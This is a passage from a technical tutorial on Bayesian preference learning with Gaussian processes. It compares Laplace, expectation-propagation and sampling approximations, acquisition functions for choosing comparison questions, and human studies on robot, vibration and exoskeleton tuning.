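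They concluded that EP is "almost always the method of choice" unless computing time is very short. EP also estimated the evidence very accurately. Some other methods predicted well but estimated the evidence poorly, which makes them risky for choosing a kernel. Kuss and Rasmussen, in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, had already found EP superior to the Laplace approximation and surprisingly close to the results of sampling.

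In a small example from the 2008 paper, with two observations and a steep likelihood, the best possible Gaussian had a divergence of 0.118 from the exact posterior. EP matched that to three decimals, while the variational method described above diverged by 0.161 and the Laplace approximation by 0.557.

An older variational method did far worse, at 3.546. It puts a separate lower bound under each likelihood factor instead of bounding the evidence as a whole. For the probit, this treats every answer as if the person had reported the noisy difference itself. In our two-option example, the variance of d would fall to 0.667 after one answer instead of 1.151. "Variational" inference can refer to different methods, so it is worth checking which one a paper used.

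The results should largely carry over to preferences, because Houlsby and colleagues showed that preference learning is classification with a special kernel. But once the answers link all the options together, any further comparison concerns a difference that the earlier ones already determine. Ordinary classification data often lack this kind of overlap, which caused trouble for EP in the case of the repeated question. EP's advantage could therefore be smaller for a decisive person who answers many questions about a few options.

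Later work on preferences supports the verdict only in part. In the sushi experiments, Simpson and Gurevych compared their variational method with an earlier model by Houlsby and others that relies partly on EP. The accuracies were nearly the same. They were 71% against 69% with the fewest comparisons, 84% against 83% with more, and 76% for both on the largest dataset. This is weak evidence about the approximations because the two models also differ in other ways, but it suggests that the choice between EP and variational inference matters little for predicting which option people prefer.

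For the probit model, Benavoli and Azzimonti sample from the posterior instead of approximating it with a Gaussian. Citing tests by Takeno and colleagues (2023), they report that sampling is more accurate for preferences than the Laplace approximation, EP or variational inference, none of which can reproduce the posterior's skew. For large datasets, such as the films and the tennis matches, they use variational inference.

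## Sampling the exact posterior, and how far the approximations miss it

We can answer most questions about the posterior using a large sample of utility functions drawn from it. If 7,000 of 10,000 sampled functions give 20 degrees a higher utility than 18, the probability that Alice prefers 20 is about 70%. We can draw these samples without knowing the evidence, the term in Bayes' rule that prevents an exact calculation.

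The simplest way to sample the exact posterior is to draw functions from the prior, use each one to simulate answers to Alice's questions, and keep only the functions that reproduce all her answers. The functions we keep are independent draws from the posterior. But the share we keep equals the evidence, which shrinks with every answer. For her first 19 answers it would be about 1 in 8,000 if neighbouring temperatures were unrelated, so 60,000 draws would take about 480 million attempts.

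### Splitting a draw into two parts

Durante's representation avoids this waste. With z again the vector of m noisy utility differences and Σ its prior covariance, a posterior draw takes three steps:

1. Draw z from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, restricted to vectors whose entries are all positive.
2. Draw g from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K − KWᵀΣ⁻¹WK.
3. Set f = KWᵀΣ⁻¹z + g.

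In the two-option example with s = 1, a person has chosen A over B once, so z is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with variance 3 and values below zero cut off. The utility difference d equals ⅔z plus Gaussian noise with variance ⅔, so all of its skewness comes from z.

The only difficult step is the restricted draw of z, and it does not involve options that Alice has never compared. For a new option x, we replace K in the last step with k(x)ᵀ and draw a matching Gaussian part. We can therefore reuse the same draws of z for every new option, as *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2021) points out. This saves a great deal of computation, because a program choosing the next question may evaluate thousands of candidates.

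Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama (2023), in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, save more by not drawing g at all. Given z, the utilities are Gaussian, so each draw of z gives an exact mean and an exact probability that one option is better than another, which we then average over the draws. The paper proves that this method never increases the random error. When we estimate the mean of d in the two-option example, the variance per draw falls from 1.15 to 0.48, so 42% as many independent draws give the same precision.

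### Linear elliptical slice sampling

Two samplers are in common use for z. Both start from a vector that satisfies the constraints and repeatedly change it. Linear elliptical slice sampling works like this:

1. Take the current vector z and draw a second vector ν from the same Gaussian, without the restriction.
2. Form the ellipse z cos φ + ν sin φ, where the angle φ runs through a full circle. The current vector is at φ = 0.
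3. Work out which angles keep every entry positive.
4. Pick one of those angles at random, with equal probability, and move there.

Suppose the current differences are 1.0 and 0.2, and the entries of ν are 0.5 and −1.0. The first difference is positive for angles between −63° and 117°, and the second for angles between −169° and 11°. The permitted arc, where both are positive, therefore runs from −63° to 11°. If we pick −30°, the new differences are 0.62 and 0.67.

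The method is correct because rotating a pair of independent draws z and ν from the same Gaussian by any angle gives another such pair, so all points on the ellipse have equal weight. The answers only rule out part of the ellipse. A formula gives the permitted arc, so the sampler never proposes a vector that it has to reject.

### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling changes one entry at a time. Let P be the inverse of Σ, which we compute once. Given all the other entries, zⱼ has a one-dimensional Gaussian distribution with

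mean = −(sum of Pⱼₖ zₖ over k ≠ j) / Pⱼⱼ and variance = 1/Pⱼⱼ.

We draw a new zⱼ from the positive part of this Gaussian for each entry in turn, and repeat this sweep many times. For example, if a person has chosen A over B twice, we draw z₁ from the positive part of a Gaussian with mean ⅔z₂ and variance 5/3, then draw z₂ the same way, with mean ⅔z₁. After each sweep, we draw d from a Gaussian with mean 0.4(z₁ + z₂) and variance 0.4.

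### Why a sampler without rejections can still be slow

Successive vectors resemble each other, so 60,000 draws carry less information than 60,000 independent ones. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation decays geometrically with the number of steps between draws, they carry only about as much information as 300 independent draws.

The elliptical sampler moves slowly when the permitted arc is short, and each answer can shorten the arc. If the m differences were independent, the arc would average 360/(m + 1) degrees, which is 180° for one answer, 18° for 19 answers and less than 4° for 100. In this case, Gibbs sampling would produce a completely new vector in one sweep, because no entry would depend on the others.

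Gibbs sampling is slow when the noisy differences are highly correlated. Suppose a decisive person (s = 0.1) gives the same answer to the same question ten times. Given nine of the noisy differences, the tenth has a standard deviation of only 0.1, but the ten together could plausibly lie anywhere between 0 and 2.5, so the sampler needs many sweeps to cross that range. Without noise, Σ may have no inverse, and it is better to sample the utilities directly under the constraint Wf > 0.

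Takeno and colleagues compared the two samplers on 50 random comparisons. Gibbs sampling took 0.54 seconds, against 1.61 for the elliptical sampler, and its draws became independent much sooner. They conjecture that the elliptical sampler would do better with many more constraints than dimensions, but z has exactly one constraint per dimension. They also drew the random pairs from a continuous space, so questions almost never shared an option, which suits Gibbs sampling.

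### Alice's temperatures

Benavoli and Azzimonti apply the elliptical sampler to Alice's 19 noise-free answers. Because there is no noise, they sample the utilities of the compared temperatures directly. They fix the amplitude at 1 because noise-free answers don't determine the overall scale of utility. They draw 60,000 utility vectors and extend them to 200 temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees.

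Neither 17 nor 18 degrees appears in the 19 answers, so the model interpolates between 16 and 19. Sampled values of f(20) − f(18) fall on both sides of zero, which leaves it uncertain whether 18 or 20 degrees has the higher utility, but the gap in the data explains only a small part of this uncertainty. If we knew the utilities of the 14 compared temperatures exactly, f(18) would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 under this kernel. Most of the uncertainty remains because the answers only partly rank those 14 temperatures and give little information about how much their utilities differ.

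With 40 answers, nearly all the sampled differences are positive, so little doubt remains. Sampling error is not a concern. The standard error of a probability near 50% is 0.2 percentage points with 60,000 independent draws, and it would be about 3 points even if the draws were equivalent to only 300 independent ones.

### Measured errors of the Gaussian approximations

With a sampler, researchers can compare the Laplace approximation and EP with something very close to the exact posterior. In their 2020 paper, Benavoli and colleagues generated 45 random comparisons among 25 points on a known wavy curve. They gave all three methods the same kernel, with an amplitude several times the noise, so that any difference came from the approximation. The exact posterior for the difference between a point and the best point was strongly skewed, and neither Gaussian approximation matched it. The paper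 plots the errors but doesn't tabulate them. Across its examples, the Laplace approximation gave too little uncertainty and EP gave too much. In their 2021 paper, with only seven comparisons, Benavoli and colleagues measured skewness of up to 1.3 in absolute value, compared with 1.0 for half a bell curve.

Takeno and colleagues objected that some earlier examples were unrealistic because every point in one region lost and every point in another won. They instead used 50 uniformly random comparisons and treated 10,000 retained draws from a Gibbs sampler as the truth. They tested a one-dimensional function drawn from the prior and three standard test functions with two, four and six dimensions. The noise on each option had a variance of 0.0001, so s = 0.014.

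The Laplace approximation underestimated every quantity measured. EP's means and credible intervals were very accurate. This contradicts the finding that EP overestimates uncertainty, though the one-sided data may explain part of the disagreement. But EP misestimated the probability that one option is better than another. When the person had already compared the two, it gave the loser too high a probability of being better. It was least reliable for probabilities near 0 or 1, and it did not rank pairs correctly by certainty.

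Takeno and colleagues also plot the errors without tabulating them, but the two-option example gives an idea of their size. The table shows the probability that B is the better option after a person has chosen A once. The last column gives the Laplace approximation's result after a correction explained below.

| Noise s | Exact | EP | Laplace | Laplace, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6% | 19.5% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
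| 0.1 | 2.2% | 9.4% | 30.2% | 4.3% |
| 0.014 | 0.3% | 9.3% | 44.3% | 1.0% |

At the noise level in Takeno and colleagues' tests, a single answer should make it nearly certain which option a person prefers, yet the Laplace approximation leaves the two options almost equally likely. EP gives the losing option about 30 times the correct probability. At s = 1, EP is almost exact. The published tests therefore cover the conditions in which Gaussian approximations do worst, and provide little evidence about how they perform for people who often contradict themselves.

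The same paper chose its kernel parameters using the Laplace estimate of the evidence, which it describes as precise enough when the noise is small. In the two-option example with s = 0.014, that estimate is 0.26, while the exact value is 0.5. All three methods used the resulting kernel, so the comparison was fair, but the kernel may have been a poor choice.

### Does the error change what the model finds?

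Poor probabilities matter if a program uses them to decide what to ask. Benavoli and colleagues tested this by searching for the maximum of standard test functions, with simulated answers in place of a person's. In the 2021 paper, they did 20 runs on each of six functions, with each run starting from 10 random comparisons and limited to 100. The exact posterior led to better options than the Laplace approximation on all six, whichever rule was used to choose the questions, and took less computing time. In one run, both models used the same kernel, so only the posterior differed. By the second question, the search with the exact posterior had reached a point very close to the maximum, while the search with the Laplace approximation was exploring the edge of the search space.

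The 2020 paper added EP and reported the same result, again with six functions and 20 repeats. It also includes a classification test that suggests a reason, which is that the program wastes questions on an item when the model underestimates how much earlier labels revealed about it. On eight datasets, the program could request 90 labels one at a time. It requested the same items repeatedly with the Laplace model, less often with EP, and least often with the exact model. The exact model was the most accurate on all eight datasets, and clearly ahead of EP on six.

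Takeno and colleagues ran a similar benchmark on 12 test functions. The Laplace-based method performed worst, and several EP-based methods stopped improving on some functions. Methods that averaged over many posterior samples made good progress per question but needed much more computing time, which matters if a person is waiting.

### Using a single sample

Their solution, which they call "hallucination believer", was to draw just one new vector z after each answer and treat it as if the person had reported those noisy differences as numbers. Given z, the posterior is an ordinary Gaussian process with the same exact formulas as for ratings, so any standard rule for choosing the next option works without further sampling.

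A single draw of z understates our uncertainty. In the two-option example, the variance of d given z is 0.67, while the full posterior variance is 1.15. The program makes up for this by drawing a new z each round, so over many rounds it tries options that are good under different plausible answers. It also explores less aggressively than a method that draws a whole utility function at random, and that method did badly on functions with four or six dimensions.

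In the experiments, the single-sample method found better options than the Gaussian approximations in about the same time, and did about as well per question as the slower sampling methods. The experiments used ten random starts per function and simulated answers with almost no noise, and the researchers leave a theoretical guarantee to future work. The method suits a program that has to keep asking questions, but for a final estimate of Alice's preferences, we should average over many draws.

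### When skewness matters

The posterior is most skewed when the answers are few and decisive, and becomes less skewed when the same question gets varying answers. If a person chooses A over B 84 times out of 100 with s = 1, the posterior for the utility difference is centered at about 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a Gaussian describes it well.

The number of answers alone does not reliably indicate how accurate the Laplace approximation is. If A wins all 100 comparisons, the posterior keeps its long right tail. Without noise, more answers only narrow the cone of permitted utility functions, so the posterior stays skewed and the approximation does not improve.

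Skewness also matters less when the model is only used to rank options than when its uncertainty estimates are reported or used to choose questions.

### Correcting a Gaussian for skewness

There is a compromise between a Gaussian and full sampling. We take any Gaussian approximation with centre c, draw a utility vector from it, and compare that vector with its mirror image on the other side of c. A Gaussian gives the two equal density, but the exact posterior usually does not. We therefore keep the original vector f with probability

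p(f | D) / (p(f | D) + p(2c − f | D)),

and otherwise use the mirror image 2c − f. The evidence cancels from this ratio, so we need only the prior and the likelihood. The method works for the logistic likelihood too, whereas the samplers for z rely on the probit.

The correction can reduce the total difference between the approximate and exact posterior densities, but never increase it. It divides the Gaussian's probability between any vector and its mirror image in the same proportion as the exact posterior does, so the only remaining error is in their combined probability, and the Gaussian already had that error.

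In the two-option example with s = 1, the correction moves the Laplace mean of d from 0.77 to 0.89, close to the exact 0.92. With s = 0.014, it lowers the probability that the loser is better from 44% to 1%. But the spread around c stays the same, because a vector and its mirror image are equally far from c, so the corrected Laplace mean is only 0.34, while the exact mean is 1.13. With EP, the correction gives a 0.4% probability that the loser is better, which is nearly right, but it raises the mean from 1.13 to 1.27. With many options, a single reflection cannot correct skewness whose direction differs between pairs.

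Benavoli and colleagues also mention a variational method that keeps the exact Gaussian part, approximates only the distribution of z, and scales to large datasets. Its drawback is that each approximation is made for computing one particular average, whereas a single set of samples can be used to estimate any posterior quantity.

### Which method to choose

| Method | Main error | Computation |
|---|---|---|
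| Laplace | Utilities too close to zero; far too unsure after decisive answers | n³ per step |
| EP | Probabilities near 0 and 1 too moderate | m × n² per pass |
| Variational, inducing points | Usually too certain; loses fine detail | Per step, independent of n and m |
| Skew-corrected Gaussian | Spread remains wrong | The Gaussian fit, plus two likelihoods per draw |
| Sampling z | Random error; may mix slowly | m³ once, then m² per draw |

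None of the samplers gives the evidence directly, so even with exact sampling we usually need an approximation to choose the kernel.

With 20 comparisons, sampling the exact posterior is the better choice, because a run takes about a second or less and the posterior tends to be most skewed when there are so few comparisons. The Laplace approximation is acceptable if only a rough ranking matters or existing software requires it.

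With 1,000 comparisons, the choice of method depends on how noisy the person's answers are and how soon we need the result. One sweep of Gibbs sampling takes about a million multiplications, so 10,000 sweeps are practical for an analysis but slow between questions. Benavoli and colleagues timed 3,100 draws on classification data with 1,000 to 4,500 observations. The Laplace approximation was always fastest, and the elliptical sampler was faster than EP above about 2,200 observations. For ordinary noise, EP is a sensible choice, with a sampling run at the end to check the important probabilities. For nearly noiseless answers, the single-sample method is better during questioning, and full sampling is better afterwards.

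If the 1,000 answers concern only a few dozen options, another exact sampler needs less computation. Given the utilities f, the entries of z are independent, so we can draw each from its own truncated Gaussian. We can then draw f given z from an ordinary Gaussian. Alternating between these two draws avoids the m × m matrix, but the sampler mixes slowly when s is small.

With 100,000 comparisons, Σ would have ten billion entries and fill 80 gigabytes, so sampling z is infeasible on ordinary hardware. If the answers concern only 100 options, each option appears in 2,000 comparisons on average, and the Laplace approximation is fast and usually accurate as long as the answers are noisy. With thousands of options, variational inference with inducing points is the practical choice. Many options will then have only a few answers each, so the posterior over their utilities may still be skewed, and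 the experiments by Benavoli and colleagues and by Takeno and colleagues are much smaller than this. A practitioner can test the approximation by running it and an exact sampler on the same random subset of 1,000 answers and comparing their predicted probabilities for new pairs.

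## Choosing which comparison to ask for next

Alice could answer all 120 questions about her sixteen temperatures in one sitting, but with 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs, and nobody will answer more than a tiny share of them. Each answer also carries at most one bit of information, because a comparison has only two possible outcomes. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) contrasts this with a person demonstrating a task to a robot, where the robot can learn something at every moment.

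We should therefore choose questions carefully, using the posterior's uncertainty about Alice's utilities. A single best estimate of those utilities would not distinguish pairs we know well from pairs we have only guessed about. An acquisition function uses the posterior to score every possible next question, and we ask Alice the one with the highest score.

The right score depends on whether we want to learn the whole utility function, so that we can predict any choice, or only to find the best option. If Alice's favourite temperature is around 20 degrees, asking whether she prefers 11 or 12 helps with the first goal but not the second. Learning the whole function takes longer, but it is useful if circumstances change. If a new rule capped her heating at 18 degrees, we could recommend the best permitted temperature without asking her anything more.

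### Information gain

For the first goal, the natural score is the amount by which we expect an answer to reduce our uncertainty about f. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is one bit at p = 50% and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain from an answer is the entropy of f now, minus its expected entropy after the answer.

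Computing this directly would require the slow refitting for each possible reply mentioned earlier, and the entropy of an entire function is not even well defined. Houlsby and colleagues avoid both problems by turning the calculation around. The gain is the average of log₂[p(f | answer)/p(f)], and by Bayes' rule that ratio equals p(answer | f)/p(answer). Therefore

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | f)].

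The first term is the entropy of our current prediction of the answer. The second is the entropy that would remain if we knew f, averaged over the posterior, and it comes only from noise in the person's answers. Both are entropies of a single yes-or-no answer, and we can compute them using only the posterior we already have.

Take a pair whose utility difference d has posterior mean m and variance v, and let s = 1. With a Gaussian posterior, the first term is h(Φ(m/√(1 + v))). The second has no exact formula, but Houlsby and colleagues noticed that h(Φ(d)) is almost exactly a bell curve, which gives

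E[H(answer | f)] ≈ C/√(v + C²) × exp(−m²/(2(v + C²))), with C² = (π ln 2)/2 ≈ 1.09.

The error is at most about 0.003 bits. The table applies these formulas to five pairs.

| What we know about the pair | m | v | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy given f | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| First is better by two units | 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
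| Roughly equal | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| First is probably better, margin unclear | 1.2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

For both the first and last pairs, we predict a 50% chance of either answer. But if we already know that the person finds the two options equal, the answer is random and we learn nothing from it. If we know nothing about the pair, the person may well have a clear preference, and we will learn from the answer which option they prefer. The fourth pair is also a better question than the third, even though we can predict its answer with 76% confidence.

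So it is a mistake to simply ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Houlsby and colleagues tested that rule on an artificial classification task with a block of noisy points at the boundary between the classes, and it did poorly because it did not distinguish noise in the labels from ignorance about the function. On several real datasets, the rule did as well as information gain, probably because those datasets had little noise.

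For Alice's first question, information gain is higher when the two temperatures are far apart. Under her kernel, asking her to compare 19 and 20 degrees would give 0.14 bits, because their utilities are probably similar, while asking about 12 and 20 degrees would give 0.41 bits.

### Easy questions, and when to stop

A question with a high information gain also tends to be easy to answer, because the second term penalises pairs that would leave the person undecided. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) compared information gain with a popular alternative called volume removal, which scores a question by how much probability the answer is expected to remove before the posterior is rescaled. They proved that showing the person the same option twice gets the best possible volume removal score, even though it reveals nothing about their preferences. Either answer removes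 half the probability, and rescaling puts it all back. Volume removal still works in practice because optimisers usually get stuck on some other question first.

People noticed the difference. Fifteen participants compared simulated movements of a car and of a throwing robot, and twelve compared movements of a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method the questions came from. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. This study's model was a weighted sum of features instead of a Gaussian process, but the argument about the scores does not depend on that.

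We can use the same score to decide when to stop asking questions. We set a minimum score for each question, in bits, to account for the person's time, and stop when every remaining question scores below its minimum. Suppose the only question available is the earlier one about A and B, with s = 1. It scores 0.41 bits the first time and 0.25 the second. The third time, it scores 0.17 bits if A won both times and 0.19 if each won once. With a minimum of 0.2 bits, we would ask twice and stop, whatever the answers were. The minimum is hard to choose because there is no natural way to convert minutes into bits.

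These methods are greedy, meaning they pick the best single question each time, because planning the best whole sequence is generally infeasible. Bıyık and colleagues give a guarantee that greedy selection gets within a fraction ε of the best possible information if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions, which is about three times as many for 95% of the information. The theorem they rely on concerns sets of questions fixed in advance, so I would not rely much on the guarantee for a program that picks each question after seeing the last answer.

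### Looking for the best option

If we only want the best option, we can ignore most of the utility function. Bayesian optimisation is the standard approach when each trial returns a number. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017), by González, Dai and colleagues, adapted it to comparisons, treating each one as a duel. An option's Copeland score is the share of other options it would probably beat, and an option that beats all the others is a Condorcet winner. If the choices come from a utility function and there are no ties, the option with the highest utility is the Condorcet winner. The paper extended the common acquisition functions to duels, and Wu and Gardner credit it with the first acquisition function for this problem. Its Gaussian process works on pairs of options, which doubles the number of input dimensions. Most later methods put the Gaussian process on the utility function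 f itself.

One simple strategy is Thompson sampling. We draw two utility functions at random from the posterior, find the best option under each, and ask the person to compare those two options. Each draw selects an option with the posterior probability that it is the best, so we soon stop asking about weak options but keep asking about uncertain ones. If both draws give the same option, we draw again. The single-sample method of Takeno and colleagues is similar, but its randomness comes from the noisy differences instead of a whole function.

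A second score is the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO, introduced by Lin and colleagues in 2022:

EUBO(x, y) = E[max(f(x), f(y))].

It is high if both options look good, or if at least one might turn out to be very good. With a Gaussian posterior it has an exact formula:

EUBO = μ(x) Φ(m/√v) + μ(y) Φ(−m/√v) + √v φ(m/√v),

where μ is the posterior mean, and m and v are again the mean and variance of the difference.

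If we had to stop asking questions now, we would recommend the option with the highest posterior mean. The third score, the knowledge gradient, is how much we expect the answer to a question to raise the highest mean.

To compare the scores, suppose we know that options P and Q both have a utility of 0.5. The utilities of R and T are unknown and independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Again, s = 1.

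| Question | Information gain | EUBO | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| R or T | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0 |
| P or R | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

Information gain picks the two unknown options. The other two scores pick a known good option and an unknown one. If R beats P, R's mean rises from 0 to 0.73 and R becomes our recommendation. This has a 36% probability, so the expected rise in the recommended option's mean is 0.36 × 0.23 = 0.08. If R beats T, R's mean rises only to 0.46, and we would still recommend P or Q. The knowledge gradient looks only one question ahead, so it gives the comparison of R and T no value, even though that comparison could be a useful first step towards a later discovery.

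### The exact knowledge gradient and its tests

With ratings, the knowledge gradient generally has no exact formula, because the answer could be any number and each would lead to a different recommendation. Wu and Gardner saw that the problem is easier with comparisons, because there are only two possible answers. The expectation is then a sum of two terms, and both can be calculated from their formula for the mean after one comparison, which is exact if the current posterior is Gaussian. To avoid solving a separate optimisation problem each time they score a pair, they search simultaneously for the two options to compare and the option to recommend after each answer.

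EUBO had served as a stand-in for the knowledge gradient. Lin and colleagues proved that when the person makes no mistakes, a question that maximises EUBO also maximises the knowledge gradient. Wu and Gardner say that EUBO is a lower bound when answers are noisy, but this cannot hold in general, because in the table EUBO is 0.70 for P against R, while the highest mean we expect after the answer is 0.58. EUBO is too high there because it is calculated as if the person always chooses the better option.

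Wu and Gardner tested the methods on six standard functions with two to seven inputs, averaging over 20 runs. Each run began with four evenly spread questions per input dimension, followed by 100 that the method chose. They set the noise so that simulated answers about pairs from the top 1% of options were wrong 10% of the time in one set of tests and 30% in the other. With the lower noise, the exact knowledge gradient beat random questions, EUBO and log expected improvement on all but one of the functions. It also beat nearly all of them with the higher noise. Log expected improvement was competitive with EUBO and the knowledge gradient even though it was designed for numerical measurements and not adapted to comparisons, which suggests that the fine details of the score may matter less than one would think.

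They also show a case where their method, the knowledge gradient, does slightly worse than EUBO. On a two-dimensional test function called Levy, with error-free answers, EUBO came within 0.0182 of the maximum after 50 questions and the knowledge gradient within 0.0191. Both had found the right region. EUBO then chose pairs close together around the estimated maximum, while the knowledge gradient kept its pairs further apart because its model used a noise level of s = 1, which made answers about close pairs seem unreliable. The gap is tiny, but the cause is general, since assuming the wrong noise level leads to the wrong questions. With a real person, the risk may instead be choosing pairs that are too close. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, warn that EUBO can waste questions on options near the optimum that people cannot tell apart. They suggest using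 information gain first and EUBO for the final refinement, but they did not test that combination.

### What regret bounds guarantee

Benchmarks cannot show that a method will eventually find the best option on a new problem. Regret bounds try to. The regret of a question is how far its two options fall short of the best option x*:

regret = 2f(x*) − f(x) − f(y).

If total regret over T questions grows more slowly than T, the average regret goes to zero, and the program ends up asking almost entirely about near-optimal options. Minimizing regret is a different aim from learning, because a program that compared the best option with itself forever would learn nothing even though its regret would be zero.

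Xu and colleagues' *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proves such a bound for a method that keeps every utility function that is reasonably compatible with the answers and acts on the most optimistic one. The proof assumes a known kernel, a limit on how complicated f can be under that kernel, and answers that follow the logistic model.

A 2026 study of a wearable robot, *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, states a bound for its own method. That method scores each option by its posterior mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and picks the two options in a pair with different multiples. With a squared-exponential kernel and d parameters, the total regret is, with high probability, at most of order

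√(β T (log T)^(d+1)),

where β controls how much the method explores. Dividing by T shows that the average regret goes to zero, but very slowly. The robot has six parameters. If we ignore constants and β, the bound on the average regret rises until about 1,100 questions and drops below 1 only after about two billion. A session has 20 questions. The theory also sets β according to T, whereas the experiments used a fixed starting value that shrank by 1% per question. The bound is a reason to think the approach is sound in principle, and is no help in predicting how a session will go.

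### Studies with people

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) reports the most informative human study of the Gaussian process model. Ten people taught a robot arm a variant of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations, and had to learn which shot speeds and angles the person liked. Everyone answered 15 questions from each of three methods, plus five random questions as a test.

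| Method | Test answers predicted | Rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The differences between the first method and the other two were statistically significant, but the test had only 50 answers (five questions for each of ten people), so 74% against 62% is 37 correct predictions against 31. The linear model in the last row can learn that a person likes hard shots or shots to the left, but not that they like a target in the middle, and well-chosen questions could not make up for that.

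Zhang and colleagues personalised the vibration of a game controller for 13 people, using four parameters such as intensity and rhythm. Each person made 40 comparisons, chosen by information gain, and rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 5. The model used the rating to set the noise for that answer, so it treated answers with the highest confidence as almost error-free and gave almost no weight to those with the lowest. At the lowest confidence, a vibration whose utility was higher by 1 had only about a 54% chance of winning under the model.

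The questions took just under 13 minutes on average. The model then predicted 48 of the 52 choices (92.3%) in a validation round. This round was fairly easy, since each person compared only four pairs. One pair set the predicted best vibration against the predicted worst, and another repeated an earlier pair with the sides swapped. The model did less well on a harder test, in which people tuned their own favourite vibration by hand. On average, it placed that favourite at the 81st percentile of all possible vibrations. Participants rated their satisfaction with the recommended vibration at 6.5 out of 7.

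In the exoskeleton study, five healthy adults walked on a treadmill at three speeds while a device assisted their hips. In each session they compared 20 pairs of assistance profiles. They then compared the optimised profile with random ones, and preferred it 90.7% of the time. Mistaken predictions were more common when the random profile resembled the optimised one.

The optimised assistance also reduced the energy people used in walking by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with wearing the device switched off. The saving was 8.6% to 13.0% compared with not wearing it, which is the more useful comparison. These physical tests had only two or three participants. In two people, peak muscle activity was about 20% higher with random profiles than with optimised ones.

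### Do chosen questions beat random ones?

The vibration and exoskeleton studies show that about 20 to 40 comparisons can be enough, but not that the choice of questions helped, because neither study had a group that answered random questions. *Asking Easy Questions* compared two ways of choosing questions with its human participants, but neither was random selection. The ten mini-golf players therefore provide the only direct evidence from people here on whether the choice of questions helps.

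Simulations give similar results. Houlsby and colleagues found clear gains over random questions on three preference datasets made from measured values, and Wu and Gardner's methods generally beat random questions at finding a maximum. The size of the advantage depends on the test questions. Bıyık and colleagues generated robot movements at random, and most were dull, such as a car edging back and forth. If most of the test questions are also about dull movements, random questions look as good as chosen ones or even better, because they train the model on the same kind of movement. The researchers therefore tested on a deliberately varied set. This is reasonable if we care equally about every kind of movement, but someone who wants to predict typical choices should expect a smaller benefit.

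### When the posterior is wrong

A program that chooses its own questions uses the posterior both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answer. Houlsby and colleagues measured how much an approximate posterior worsens the choice of question on a cancer classification dataset. They used long sampling runs to find the most informative question available, then checked how informative the question chosen from an approximate posterior was. On average, the chosen question lost 7.5% of the available information with expectation propagation and 42% with the Laplace approximation. Their bell-curve shortcut for the entropy lost only 0.2%, so nearly all of the loss came from approximating the posterior.

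The two-option example shows how this happens. Suppose a person has chosen A over B once, and we are considering asking again.

| Noise s | True information gain | Gain according to Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The Laplace approximation does no harm for an ordinary person, but for a decisive one it makes a nearly pointless question look more than five times as informative as it is, because it underestimates how much the first answer settled. This is consistent with experiments by Benavoli and colleagues in which a Laplace-based program repeatedly requested the same items. The vibration study used the Laplace approximation and treated confident answers as almost error-free, the conditions under which this problem is worst, so its questions may have been less efficient than necessary.

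The kernel can also lead to poor choices of question. Houlsby and colleagues found that choosing by information gain did badly over the first few questions on some datasets, and suspected that kernel parameters fixed in advance had led to odd choices. Their remedy is to ask the first few questions at random, fit the kernel to those answers, and only then choose questions by information gain.

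## What comparisons cannot reveal, and people who do not fit the model

Better approximations and well-chosen questions bring us closer to the exact posterior. However, some facts about Alice would stay hidden even if she answered every possible question any number of times. The exact posterior can also be wrong if her answers don't follow the likelihood.

### What unlimited answers leave open

The likelihood depends only on differences between values of f, so adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it. Comparisons can show that Alice prefers 20 degrees to 14, but not whether she likes either temperature. She could give the same answers if she were comfortable at both or miserable at both.

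Comparisons also don't determine the scale of f. As Wu and Gardner pointed out, a modeller can absorb the noise into that scale, since doubling both s and every utility leaves every choice probability unchanged. Even unlimited answers therefore determine differences in utility only as multiples of s. If Alice never makes a mistake, they determine only the order of the options, because any increasing transformation of f predicts the same answers.

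It may seem odd that we learn more from a person who makes mistakes. The mistakes help only because the model assumes a particular link between how often they happen and how close two utilities are. Suppose a person picks x over y 76% of the time. Every row of this table fits that rate perfectly:

| Assumed noise | f(x) − f(y) |
|---|---|
| Probit, s = 1 | 0.71 |
| Probit, s = 3 | 2.12 |
| Logistic, standard form | 1.15 |
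| Logistic, rescaled so that the noise has standard deviation 1 | 0.64 |

The first two rows describe the same person in different units. The first and last rows use the same unit and still differ by 11%.

With a third option, we can test the curve. If x beats y 76% of the time and y beats z 76% of the time, the probit curve predicts that x beats z 92.1% of the time, and the logistic curve predicts 90.9%. But even if we knew the first two rates exactly, we would need about 2,000 answers about x and z to tell these predictions apart with reasonable confidence.

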